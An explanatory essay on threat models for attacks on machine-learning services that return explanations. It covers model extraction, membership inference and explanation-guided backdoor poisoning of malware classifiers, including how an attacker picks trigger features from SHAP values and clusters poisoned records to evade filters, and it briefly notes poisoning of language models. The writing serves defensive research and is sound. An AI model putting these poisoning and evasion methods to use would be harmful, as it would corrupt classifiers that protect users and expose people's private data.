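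Finally, an owner may release a global artifact, such as a small decision tree that approximates the whole malware classifier. Anyone who downloads the tree can study it indefinitely without querying the owner's model, and the owner can't take it back. Naretto and colleagues found in 2022 that such a global surrogate can reveal more about membership in the training data than the model it approximates.

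The caller, the data subject and the adversary also need naming, because the path alone doesn't show who is attacking whom. Someone who asks a hospital's model about a neighbour is both caller and adversary, and the neighbour is the data subject. The six-part formula has no place for these roles, so the threat model has to state them separately.

Security companies have particular trouble telling malicious callers from legitimate ones. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers sometimes design explanations for analysts or model developers but also expose them to adversaries, and that users and adversaries handle explanations in much the same way. A malware author with a paid account looks like any other customer who wants to know why a file was flagged. Explanations meant for developers are easier to protect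 because they don't have to leave the company.

### How much the explanation adds

Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as the attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures success, A is the attacker, o is the prediction output and e is the explanation. K is the attacker's other knowledge and Q is the query budget, and both must be the same in the two terms. Ezzeddine and colleagues ran their membership attack with and without counterfactuals and found a marginal leakage of 19 percentage points of accuracy. For model extraction, M might be the copy's fidelity after a fixed number of queries. A researcher can also fix the fidelity and count how many fewer queries the attacker needs with the explanation.

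The result depends heavily on Q. On the shopping data in the previous section, Hamdache and colleagues' best counterfactual attack was 25.8 points more accurate than an attack with one query and no explanation, but only about 7.6 points more accurate than an attack with 10,000 queries per record and no explanation. A company that strictly limits queries therefore has more reason to worry about what the explanation adds than a company that allows 10,000 queries per record, although the second company may well have the larger total leak.

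The marginal leakage also depends on o, because an explanation may add a lot to a bare label but nothing to a detailed score. Shokri and colleagues found that explanations added nothing when their attacker could already compute the model's loss. In that case the marginal leakage is zero, but the service still leaks information through its scores.

The formula is difficult to apply in practice because it has the same attacker on both sides, and an attack built to read counterfactuals can't run without them. The researcher must therefore choose some other attack as the baseline, and a weak one makes the explanation look more dangerous than it is. Suya and colleagues' experience with older attacks suggests that this happens easily. The best available defence is to put as much effort into the baseline as into the new attack.

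### Two black-box services compared

Suppose the malware service and an online lender both hide their models but return SHAP values. The table describes one plausible attack on each.

| Part of the description | Malware service | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and asset (G) | Copy the model, which the company owns | Recover an applicant's income and debts |
| Knowledge of the model (K_M) | The features, perhaps the type of model | The names of the features |
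| Prediction output (O) | Label | Score |
| Explanation (A_E) | SHAP values for the attacker's own files, released by the service | SHAP values from an applicant's leaked report, plus the attacker's own |
| Other data (K_D) | A collection of malware and goodware | Invented applications; realistic ones help |
| Queries (Q) | Hundreds or more, each chosen after the last answer | About 100 prepared in advance, then none per victim |
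| Caller, data subject and adversary | The attacker is caller and adversary; the files describe no person | The applicant is caller and data subject; the attacker is someone else |

The explanations also help the two attackers in different ways. The malware attacker could copy the model from labels alone, given enough queries. The SHAP values mainly reduce the number of queries needed, so the company can make the attack harder by limiting queries. The lender's attacker could learn very little from a single score, so nearly all of that leak comes from the explanation. Limiting queries does not protect an applicant whose report is stolen after the attacker has finished preparing.

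The damage also lasts longer in the lender's case. Retraining the security company's classifier gradually makes the stolen copy less useful, but however often the lender retrains its model, the thief will still know the applicant's income. Someone told only that the threat is a "black-box attacker with access to SHAP values" would have no reason to treat the two services differently.

### Attackers who change route

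A detailed description of the attacker can give a defender false confidence. Suppose the security company decides that the SHAP values it releases are its main risk, and stops releasing them. An attacker can still collect labels from the service, train a surrogate model on them and compute SHAP values from the surrogate. The company's defense only covers attackers who rely on the released values. A defender who plans for a very strong attacker from the start is less likely to make this mistake.

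Oksuz and colleagues reasonably reply that listing the routes helps a defender notice the switch. They treat attacker-derived explanations as a separate path, and they ask anyone who tests a defence to report the channels it leaves open. They also complain that researchers often test defences against a fixed attacker who doesn't try to get around them. The company in the example would have done better to write a second description, replacing the released explanation with a derived one, before deciding to turn anything off.

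That second description might change the company's decision about whether to release explanations. If derived explanations are as useful to the attacker as released ones, turning off the released ones takes information away from honest customers and does little to hinder the attacker. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest this is the case for images of faces. In a model extraction study by Yan and colleagues, derived explanations gave the attacker only part of the advantage that released ones did, so the company would need to test its own case.

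The reply is weaker against routes nobody has listed. The five paths come from published studies, mostly on images and tables, and an attacker could use an unpublished method. The analysis also takes work, because three goals and five paths give 15 combinations before the defender varies the attacker's data or query budget. The defender can dismiss many of these quickly (a company that has never released a global surrogate can cross off that path), but still has to check them, and repeat the check when the service changes.

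### No place for tampering

None of the six parts records what the attacker can change. Two attackers on the malware service might read the same SHAP values, hold the same files and be able to send the same number of queries, while only one of them can get 1,000 files into the next training set. G can record that this attacker wants to plant a backdoor, but no part records that they can. K_D covers the data an attacker holds, not the data they can insert.

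The survey by Oksuz and colleagues covers extraction, membership inference and inversion, but not poisoning. They list XRAND, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, but note that it was evaluated on backdoors and that nobody has validated it against the three kinds of attack they study.

Even within that scope, an attacker's ability to read data can be hard to separate from the ability to change it. Hamdache and colleagues' attacker needs some records whose membership in the training set is already known, and could get them in one way by helping to train a shared model. A participant knows which records went in because they supplied them. They could presumably have altered those records first, but the threat model includes their role only as a source of knowledge.

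AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025), has the opposite gap. For models that make predictions, it sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising privacy. It also lists six capabilities: control of training data, the model, test data and source code, query access, and "label limit", which records whether the attacker can choose the labels of training records. These capabilities cover most of the backdoor attack on the malware service, where the attacker controls some training data but not its labels, controls the malware that will later carry the trigger, and has query access. But NIST defines query access as receiving labels or confidence scores, which leaves out the SHAP values the attacker uses to choose the trigger.

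Researchers who study attacks on explanations themselves classify attackers in yet another way. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, distinguish attackers who manipulate an input, the model or the whole system. Their attacker wants to change the explanation, or to change the prediction while keeping the explanation the same, so that an analyst notices nothing. They treat data poisoning as a form of model manipulation and say its relevance to such attacks is an open question. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, include poisoning and backdoors among the established ways to corrupt an explanation. Both surveys mainly consider attackers who want to falsify the explanation, whereas the backdoor attacker on the malware service wants it to be accurate.

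The security company could combine these schemes by adding write access to the six-part description as a seventh element. This element would be harder to fill in than the others, because the company can find out what its service discloses by reading the documentation and sending a few queries, but it can't so easily find out how many of last month's submissions came from one attacker.

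## The case for assuming an attacker who can tamper with training data at will

Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper with the training data almost at will, rather than estimating how many files an attacker can get into the training set. They designed their defence, XRAND, to work even against such an attacker. Researchers who plan this way usually accept that few real attackers are so powerful, but they worry that a defender who guesses the attacker's limits may guess wrong.

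### One person who reads explanations and submits files

The attacker is an ordinary user of the malware-detection service who sends it their own files and adds up each feature's SHAP values. Suppose the total over 1,000 files is +120 for network connections and −90 for the linker version (which identifies the tool that assembled the program). The attacker would choose the linker version, because its negative total means it pushes the classifier towards labelling files as goodware overall.

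They pick several features like this and use the chosen values as the trigger, first in the harmless files they submit for training and later in malware.

Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who can both query the model and supply training data, which are separate powers. The attacker sees no more than any other customer but can tamper with the training data "at his discretion without major constraints".

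### How the assumption moved from an attack to a defence

That wording comes from an earlier paper about the attack itself, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Severi and colleagues asked whether backdoors, which researchers had mostly studied in image recognition, would also work on malware classifiers. Many earlier studies let the attacker run the whole training process, as if the victim had outsourced it. Severi and colleagues thought this didn't fit security companies, which are generally risk-averse and keep control of their own training.

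They therefore confined the attacker to the data, and started with one who is "free to tamper with the training data without major constraints". They called this attacker unrestricted and used it to study the attack under the worst conditions for the defender. They then considered weaker attackers. One saw only part of the training data, and others lacked access to the model or knowledge of its design. Another could change only features that can be altered without breaking the program.

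Nguyen and colleagues designed their defence, XRAND, against the unrestricted attacker that Severi and colleagues had assumed, and described that attacker in almost the same words. Severi and colleagues' attack was easier to carry out under this assumption, so their result may not hold for attackers with less freedom. For XRAND, the same assumption makes a successful test more convincing, because a powerful attacker is harder to stop.

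XRAND's threat model assumes the worst case for the attacker's ability to tamper with training data, but not for their access to the model. Severi and colleagues' unrestricted attacker could compute SHAP values directly from the target model, while Nguyen and colleagues' attacker has to get them from the service. XRAND depends on this restriction because it adds noise to the explanations that the service returns. Someone who had stolen the model could compute accurate SHAP values and ignore the noisy ones.

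### What tampering "at will" includes

The number of poisoned records is the most obvious part of write access, and Nguyen and colleagues' threat model sets no maximum. Their experiments include a poisoning rate of 1%, which is 6,000 files on EMBER, a public malware dataset with 600,000 training files.

It also matters which part of the data the attacker can reach. Adding files to the user-submitted portion is much easier than altering or deleting files in the company's own collection. Nguyen and colleagues describe their threat model in terms of the whole training dataset, but for their mathematical guarantee they assume that the attacker can't change the proprietary files. Their attacker is better described as able to add records freely than as able to rewrite the dataset.

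Nguyen and colleagues let the attacker's trigger use any feature in each added record, to test XRAND against the strongest adversary. In a real program, however, changing one feature may change others or stop the program from running.

The only explicit restriction is that each value in the trigger must already occur in the data. If no program in the dataset has more than 40 sections, the attacker can't use a section count of 5,000. Severi and colleagues similarly took values only from harmless programs, because a program file's format doesn't allow arbitrary values. But the restriction applies to each value separately, so an attacker can still combine values that never occur together in a real program. One of Severi and colleagues' methods produced such combinations after only three or four features.

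Even Severi and colleagues' unrestricted attacker is limited to clean-label attacks, because several antivirus engines label the submitted files and an attacker couldn't control them all. Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss labels separately, but they defend against the same attack.

An attacker who controls only the labels can do much less damage than one who also controls the features. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports this result for a label-only attack against a defender who filtered the training data.

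Finally, the attacker may have some control over timing. They have to read explanations from one version of the classifier and poison a later one, so the attack works only if the company retrains while the same features still matter. They may also be able to submit everything in a week or spread it over a year. Koh and colleagues describe a filter from 2008 that relies on attacks appearing only in short bursts, which an attacker who spreads submissions out could evade.

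In both malware papers, the attacker also prefers to use few poisoned files and a small trigger to avoid being noticed. The strength of this preference depends on the defender. If nobody checks the submissions, the attacker has little reason to limit either.

### Why secrecy is a poor limit

The company could rely on what the attacker doesn't know, such as how it screens submitted files. Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of protection. In 1883 the linguist August Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it, as Petitcolas (2023) recounts in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Only the key should need to be secret, because users can change it easily. Claude Shannon later summarized the idea as "the enemy knows the system".

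*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a secret if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Random noise that the system draws afresh for each query meets both conditions. The malware company's secrets meet them less well, because the company couldn't easily replace its proprietary collection and its explanations reveal a good deal about its model. An attacker may even be able to work out the screening rules by submitting different kinds of file and watching which ones affect later verdicts.

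Kerckhoffs' principle is a good argument for XRAND's assumption that the attacker is well informed, but it doesn't support the assumption that the attacker can insert many files. A company can publish its screening rules in full and still accept only ten files a month from each customer.

### Attackers who study the filter

Screening often works by removing records that look unusual. Koh and colleagues tested five such filters on several datasets, including a collection of emails for training spam classifiers. One filter removed records far from the average of their class, and another removed records far from their nearest neighbours. A third trained a model on all the data and discarded the records that the model fitted badly. The filters defeated every existing attack Koh and colleagues tried.

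They then designed attacks to evade the filters. The nearest-neighbour filter detects isolated records, so they put the poisoned records in tight clusters. For the other filters, they searched for the most damaging records that would still pass. Adding 3 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones raised the spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, even with the filters in use.

Koh and colleagues let their attacker see the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. They admit that a real attacker might not have all this, but they want defences to hold against one who does. Knowing the test data mattered only moderately, since their most effective attack still raised the error rate to 19% without it. Knowing the training method mattered more against the filter that removes badly fitted records, which prevented much of the damage when the defender trained the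 classifier in a way the attacker hadn't expected.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about the malware service. The classifiers were linear, and the attacker chose the labels and tried to cause as many errors as possible instead of planting a backdoor. But Severi and colleagues' stealthiest backdoor, which used correctly labelled files, also got past the three filters they tried. A filter's performance against old attacks seems to be a poor predictor of its performance against an attacker who has studied it.

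### One guarantee for many attackers

A guarantee against a strong attacker also holds against any attacker who can do only some of the same things. If the company can prove that no set of 1,000 added files will change a certain verdict, it doesn't need to know which sets a real attacker could write, disguise and submit. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse.

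The proof would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives the prospect of stronger attacks as a reason to develop provable defences. Koh and colleagues call provable security under a well-defined threat model the "gold standard".

One condition of the argument is that the weaker attacker's powers must be a subset of the stronger one's. An attacker who can insert 1,000 files but sees only noisy explanations is not strictly stronger than one who can insert ten files and has stolen the model. XRAND might stop the first attacker but not the second.

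The other condition is that the defender has a proof, or has at least searched very hard for attacks. Experiments that test only one fixed attack method show that this method fails, which is much weaker than a guarantee against everything allowed by a threat model in which the attacker can do almost anything. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to design new attacks against their own defences, and they think tests that use only existing attacks have very limited value.

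Another reason for worst-case analysis, which doesn't depend on predicting attackers, is that random tests rarely find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A good backdoor is a failure of this kind, since the trigger should almost never occur by chance. The company could measure its classifier's accuracy on millions of ordinary files and see nothing wrong until the attacker released malware with the trigger.

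### The precedent of differential privacy

Privacy researchers have already adopted a standard, differential privacy, that must hold for every possible dataset, regardless of where the data came from. As Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversary Instantiation*, this includes datasets someone constructed to be as bad as possible. An attacker who wrote every record except one person's still can't learn more about that person than the privacy budget allows.

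For example, suppose a service publishes the sum of some numbers plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If a record could contain any number, the attacker could choose two datasets that are all zeros except for one record, which is 2σ in the first and −2σ in the second. The sign of the published sum would then almost always reveal which dataset the service had used. The service can prevent this without assuming that people will submit reasonable numbers, by limiting each number to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, and scaling the noise to that range.

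Nasr and colleagues tested whether assuming such an attacker exaggerates the danger. They trained models on handwritten digits with a privacy budget of ε = 2 and simulated increasingly powerful attackers. The strongest could choose the dataset, tamper with the updates during training and watch every intermediate step. It learned as much as the theory allows, so nobody can prove a stricter limit without assuming a weaker attacker. Attackers with more realistic powers learned much less.

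A worst-case limit can therefore be exactly right and still be a poor guide to the usual danger. As a result, Nasr and colleagues report, some developers choose budgets so large that the guarantee is almost meaningless, hoping that real attackers will do much worse than the theory permits. They cite an argument that ε = 100,000 might be safe for some language models. Developers who choose such budgets are relying on a guess about real attackers, which the worst-case definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

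Differential privacy also gives less protection against poisoning than this precedent might suggest. Its guarantee covers a change to one record, which can make a result at most e^ε times as likely. Applying the guarantee k times gives a limit of e^(kε) for k records. At ε = 0.1, changing ten records can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely, but for 1,000 records the factor is e^100, which is no limit in practice. A small privacy budget can therefore protect one person from an attacker who wrote everyone else's records, but it doesn't protect the classifier from an attacker who wrote 1,000 of them.

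### Why the attacker still needs a limit

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole training set or edit the finished model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats unconstrained attackers as a sanity check for experiments, because such attackers can typically get past any defence. Carlini and colleagues add that a defence without a stated threat model is either trivial or impossible to refute, since nobody knows what it is meant to protect against.

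For poisoning, theorists have calculated how much tampering any learner can withstand. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which appeared in its final form in 1993, consider a learner that receives labelled examples one at a time. With probability η, an attacker replaces the next example with anything they like. The attacker knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. If the learner must keep its error rate below ε, then for practically any learning problem

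η < ε / (1 + ε)

Here ε is the target error rate, not a privacy budget. For an error rate below 5%, the attacker's share of the training data must be less than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

Their proof describes two situations that look the same to the learner. Suppose there are four kinds of file, A, B, C and D. In situation 1, the malware is 95% B and 5% A, and the goodware is 95% D and 5% C. In situation 2, A and C are swapped, so the malware is 95% B and 5% C, and the goodware is 95% D and 5% A.

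In situation 1, the attacker submits C files labelled as malware and A files labelled as goodware. In situation 2, they do the opposite. If the attacker supplies 4.76% of the examples, the files labelled as malware look like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 4.76%, honest | 90.48%, honest | 4.76%, from the attacker |
| Situation 2 | 4.76%, from the attacker | 90.48%, honest | 4.76%, honest |

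The learner receives only the percentages, which are the same in both rows. The files labelled as goodware also match. However the learner classifies A and C, its error rate will be at least 5% in at least one of the situations. Setting the attacker's share η equal to the honest share of the rare files, ε(1 − η), gives the general formula.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the percentages stay the same. Just below the limit, learning is possible in principle but takes a very large number of examples, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. Random mistakes are far less harmful: if the only errors are random wrong labels, many efficient algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy when almost half the labels are wrong, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains.

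Real classifiers may do much worse than Kearns and Li's limit requires. With 3 poisoned records per 100 clean ones, the limit rules out any guarantee of an error rate below 3%. Koh and colleagues' attacks produced an error rate of 24%. They point out that if a learner directly minimised its number of mistakes, this much poison would add at most about three percentage points of error, at least on the training data. But minimising mistakes directly can be computationally very hard, so practical learners minimise a smoother measure of error, which lets a few badly fitted records have a large effect.

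The formula doesn't apply directly to the malware backdoor. In the proof, every example the attacker supplies has the wrong label, but the malware attacker can't choose labels. The formula also concerns the error rate on naturally occurring files, which almost never contain the trigger, so a classifier could meet a 1% error target and still let through every piece of malware that carries it. To rule that out, the company needs a guarantee about individual files.

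### Certificates by voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee of this kind. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on each new input. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part based only on that record's contents, so adding one record can't move the others. Training is also deterministic, so the same records always produce the same model.

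An added record therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote. Suppose the malware company trains 50 models, and 36 of them classify a file as malware while 14 classify it as goodware. Ten added records could change at most ten votes, leaving malware ahead by 26 to 24. An eleventh could produce a tie, so the malware verdict is guaranteed to hold against any 10 added records, or any 11 if the company counts ties as malware.

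The attacker may know the whole system, including the formula that assigns records to parts, and may give the added records any features and labels. The only limit is the number of records they add. The calculation already assumes that every added record changes a vote, so designing the records more cleverly can't do more damage. Putting 1,000 records into the same part would still change only one vote.

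Adding or deleting a record counts as one change. Altering a record counts as two, because it amounts to deleting the old version and adding a new one, possibly in a different part. The 36 to 14 vote would therefore be certain to survive only five altered records.

The method also works against backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data, a condition given in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The certificate guarantees that the added records haven't changed the verdict, which is of little use if the verdict was already wrong. The condition could fail when the attacker builds the trigger from features that the classifier already associates with goodware.

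In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the strength of the guarantee depended heavily on the task. At least half of the test images of handwritten digits had certificates against more than 500 added records, but the figure was nine for the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. That figure rose to over 300 when Levine and Feizi assumed that the attacker could change only labels, because each model could then safely learn from all the images and needed only the labels from its own part. The malware company can't use that version, since it trusts its labels more than the submitted files.

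Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes but leaves less data for each model. To certify a verdict against the 6,000 poisoned files in the EMBER example, the winning side would need a lead of at least 12,000 votes. Even if every model agreed, that would take at least 12,000 models, each trained on about 50 of the 600,000 files. Models trained on so little data seem unlikely to classify malware well.

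A better method may not change this much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the number of poisoned records any defence can withstand is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean records a learner needs to get the answer right. If a malware classifier needed 10,000 files to judge a certain program correctly, a dataset of 600,000 could tolerate about 60 poisoned files. The estimate could be off by a constant factor, and nobody has proved the conjecture in general. If it holds, voting is already close to the best possible defence, and the company would need some other way to stop an attacker from submitting thousands of files.

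## The case for modelling attackers on what real ones can do

To certify its verdicts against 6,000 poisoned files, the security company would have to rely on thousands of models that had each learned from very little data. It would then misjudge more ordinary files every day, even if nobody ever submitted 6,000 poisoned ones. Researchers who hold the third view think the protection is usually not worth these extra errors. They want defenders to find out what real attackers can access and what resources that takes, and to concentrate on stopping those attackers.

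Besides reducing accuracy, strong defences take computing power and staff time, and XRAND scrambles explanations that honest customers read. Engineers who work for a year on defending against a rare attack can't use that time to stop a common one, such as repacking malware until it evades detection.

### How often the attacker has to show up

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made this argument about inputs that attackers design to fool a finished model. That is a different attack from poisoning, but the reasoning about cost carries over. Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by a and lowers it on attackers' inputs by b. If attackers send a share p of all inputs, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when p·b > (1 − p)·a, or

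p > a / (a + b)

For example, a defence might raise the malware classifier's error rate on ordinary files from 1% to 2% and cut the attackers' success rate from 90% to 40%. Then a is 1 point and b is 50, so the defence is worth using only if more than 1/51 of the files, about 2%, come from attackers using this technique. If the company considers a missed attack ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to 1/501, or about 0.2%. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the attack it was trained to resist.

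Extra errors on ordinary inputs can also help attackers directly. A malware author with a hundred samples can submit them all unchanged and release the ones that pass. Gilmer and colleagues point out that many published defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this crude attack easier.

The formula treats p as fixed, though, and a known weakness attracts attackers. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, also disagreed with the others about how to count errors. He thought it matters whether an attacker can find an error easily and use it repeatedly, as with a backdoor, however rare the error is among all possible inputs. But he thought it too pessimistic to assume that an attacker is always present, so both sides want to estimate the danger and disagree about how to do it.

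### Attackers take the easy way in

Researchers often motivate their work with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car.

A realistic attacker can be stronger than the one a defence is designed to stop. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed assume an attacker who can make only small changes to a randomly chosen input. A malware author can write a whole new file, which only has to run and evade detection. When Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for images of handwritten digits against an attacker who could change the background freely, the attack succeeded every time.

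Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals use the methods in research papers, many of which use the model's gradient to find the most damaging change. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages simply looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the people who made the pages had used tricks that were decades old.

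Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block high-volume attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the sender gets no immediate verdict. A spammer who copied one of the models would still have to get past the rest of the filter. The same may be true of the malware company, if it checks files in other ways before and after the classifier.

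Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include both. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common.

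*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients and usually can't query it. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks there and little benefit, though it relies on earlier work for the claim that nobody has seen such an attack. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers work less well against real cloud services than the published success rates of over 95% suggest.

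Unlike these systems, the malware service in the running example lets outsiders query it and returns SHAP values, so its attackers don't need to compute gradients to learn which features matter.

### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) report the largest survey on this question in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry filled in the questionnaire, 201 of them completely. Grosse and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About half had models in production, and 13.7% (about 37 people) worked in cybersecurity. The table shows their answers about third-party access. Participants not counted in the table gave another answer or none.

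| | No access | Open to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Sending queries | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 37.0% | 49.1% |

An attacker needs access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs to plant a backdoor and then use it. Only 4.7% of participants allowed access to both. Attackers also tend to have access to less data than researchers assume. For comparison, Grosse and colleagues used a review of 16 poisoning papers. In 13 of them, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, the attacker could alter more.

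Participants mostly set very tight query limits or none. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. Only 12% chose a limit between 100 and 100,000, the range that most published model-copying attacks require. This mismatch is less reassuring for services that return explanations, since some of the membership attacks described earlier need one query per record.

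Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six kinds of attack they studied are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers can do more than real ones can. Their figures probably understate how exposed the malware company is. They grouped a company's clients with its employees in the questionnaire, and the attacker on the malware service may well be a client. A company could also truthfully say that outsiders have no access to its training data while adding strangers' files to that data every day. Among participants who kept their training data closed, more than 40% took at least some of it from public sources, where someone could have altered it.

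Practitioners' opinions are a less reliable guide than their descriptions of access. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited in 2023. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result suggests that some engineers may be unconcerned because they know little about the attacks. Following practitioners' concerns also wouldn't necessarily mean less work on poisoning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most research is on evading finished models.

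### What it costs to control the training data

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates what an attacker's powers would cost in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them. Earlier work on attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy had assumed that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the devices. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 a phone, buying them would cost over $6 billion.

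Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for assuming that an attacker controls at most 0.1% of devices if they can only change the data on them, and 0.01% if they break into the devices and write the updates directly. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million. An attacker with that many phones could steal passwords or commit advertising fraud, which would probably pay better than making a keyboard's suggestions worse.

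Defences designed for much stronger attackers can make a model less accurate. Averaging the updates from 1,000 devices produced a model with 86.6% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Krum, a well-known defence that keeps one update and discards the others, reduced accuracy to 46.9%, and two methods with certificates reduced it to 74.2% and 64.1%. Limiting the size of each update left accuracy at 86.6%, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found that defences like this were enough at realistic levels of attack.

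These ceilings don't apply to the malware service. Its attacker needs files and accounts, which cost far less than phones, and Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider already keeps out fake accounts. They also don't cover backdoors. The security company can still use their method by asking what each extra 1,000 accepted files would cost the attacker and what else the attacker could do with the money.

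Other researchers have since called for or adopted realistic threat models. *BadSampler* (2024) presents a poisoning attack designed to work within Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) object that studies of language models often assume, without justification, that attackers can access training data, although developers filter and control that data carefully.

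### Why security companies don't fit the outsourcing model

Much of the research on backdoors takes its threat model from the 2017 BadNets paper, which describes two situations. In one, the victim hands all of the training to the attacker and can only check the finished model on test data. In the other, the victim downloads a trained model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on their own data.

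Neither situation fits security companies well because, as Severi and colleagues noted, even those that rent hardware prefer to keep control of their training software. An attacker without access to that software can't rewrite the training procedure or edit the finished model.

The argument doesn't rule out poisoned data. A good malware classifier needs tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files, and companies get many of them from platforms that anyone can submit to. Checking so many files takes specialist staff and tools.

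Severi and colleagues don't cite a survey for their claim about security companies, but two of the four authors worked at one, FireEye, during the research. The claim wouldn't hold for industry in general. Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners, and 48.1% said they fine-tune models from third parties, while only 24.3% said they use no such models. A security company that started from a downloaded model would face the same risk.

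### Attacks that nobody records

Defenders of worst-case planning reply that records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. If companies detected one backdoor in 50 and attackers planted ten in a year, there would be an 82% chance that nobody found any of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues concede that attacks that lower accuracy by a few percentage points may also go unnoticed. A provider whose model is right 80% of the time may never learn that it could have reached 85%. Apruzzese and colleagues also ended a conference talk by admitting that they couldn't yet prove the claim in their title.

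The lack of recorded attacks is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare, though it doesn't suggest that they are common either. Some attacks are also easier to notice than others. Someone who uses a backdoor has to release malware that gets past the classifier, and if it infects enough computers, analysts will probably find it and may ask why the classifier missed it. Membership inference leaves no similar evidence, because the attacker only reads the model's answers, so the argument that attacks go unnoticed is stronger for attacks on privacy than for backdoors.

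*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. The paper assumes this without testing it. If the assumption is right, searching the record for gradient attacks would miss attackers who reach the same result by trial and error.

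### Attackers who improve

A second reply is that attackers can change their methods faster than companies can rebuild their systems. Defences do often fail soon after researchers start looking for ways around them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports new techniques that got past seven of the nine defences it examined, all from the same conference. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of poisoning language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data.

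Published tests often miss this danger. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Most tested only attackers who control the labels, and hardly any tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Abad and colleagues retested some of the defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, and these defences performed much worse than published.

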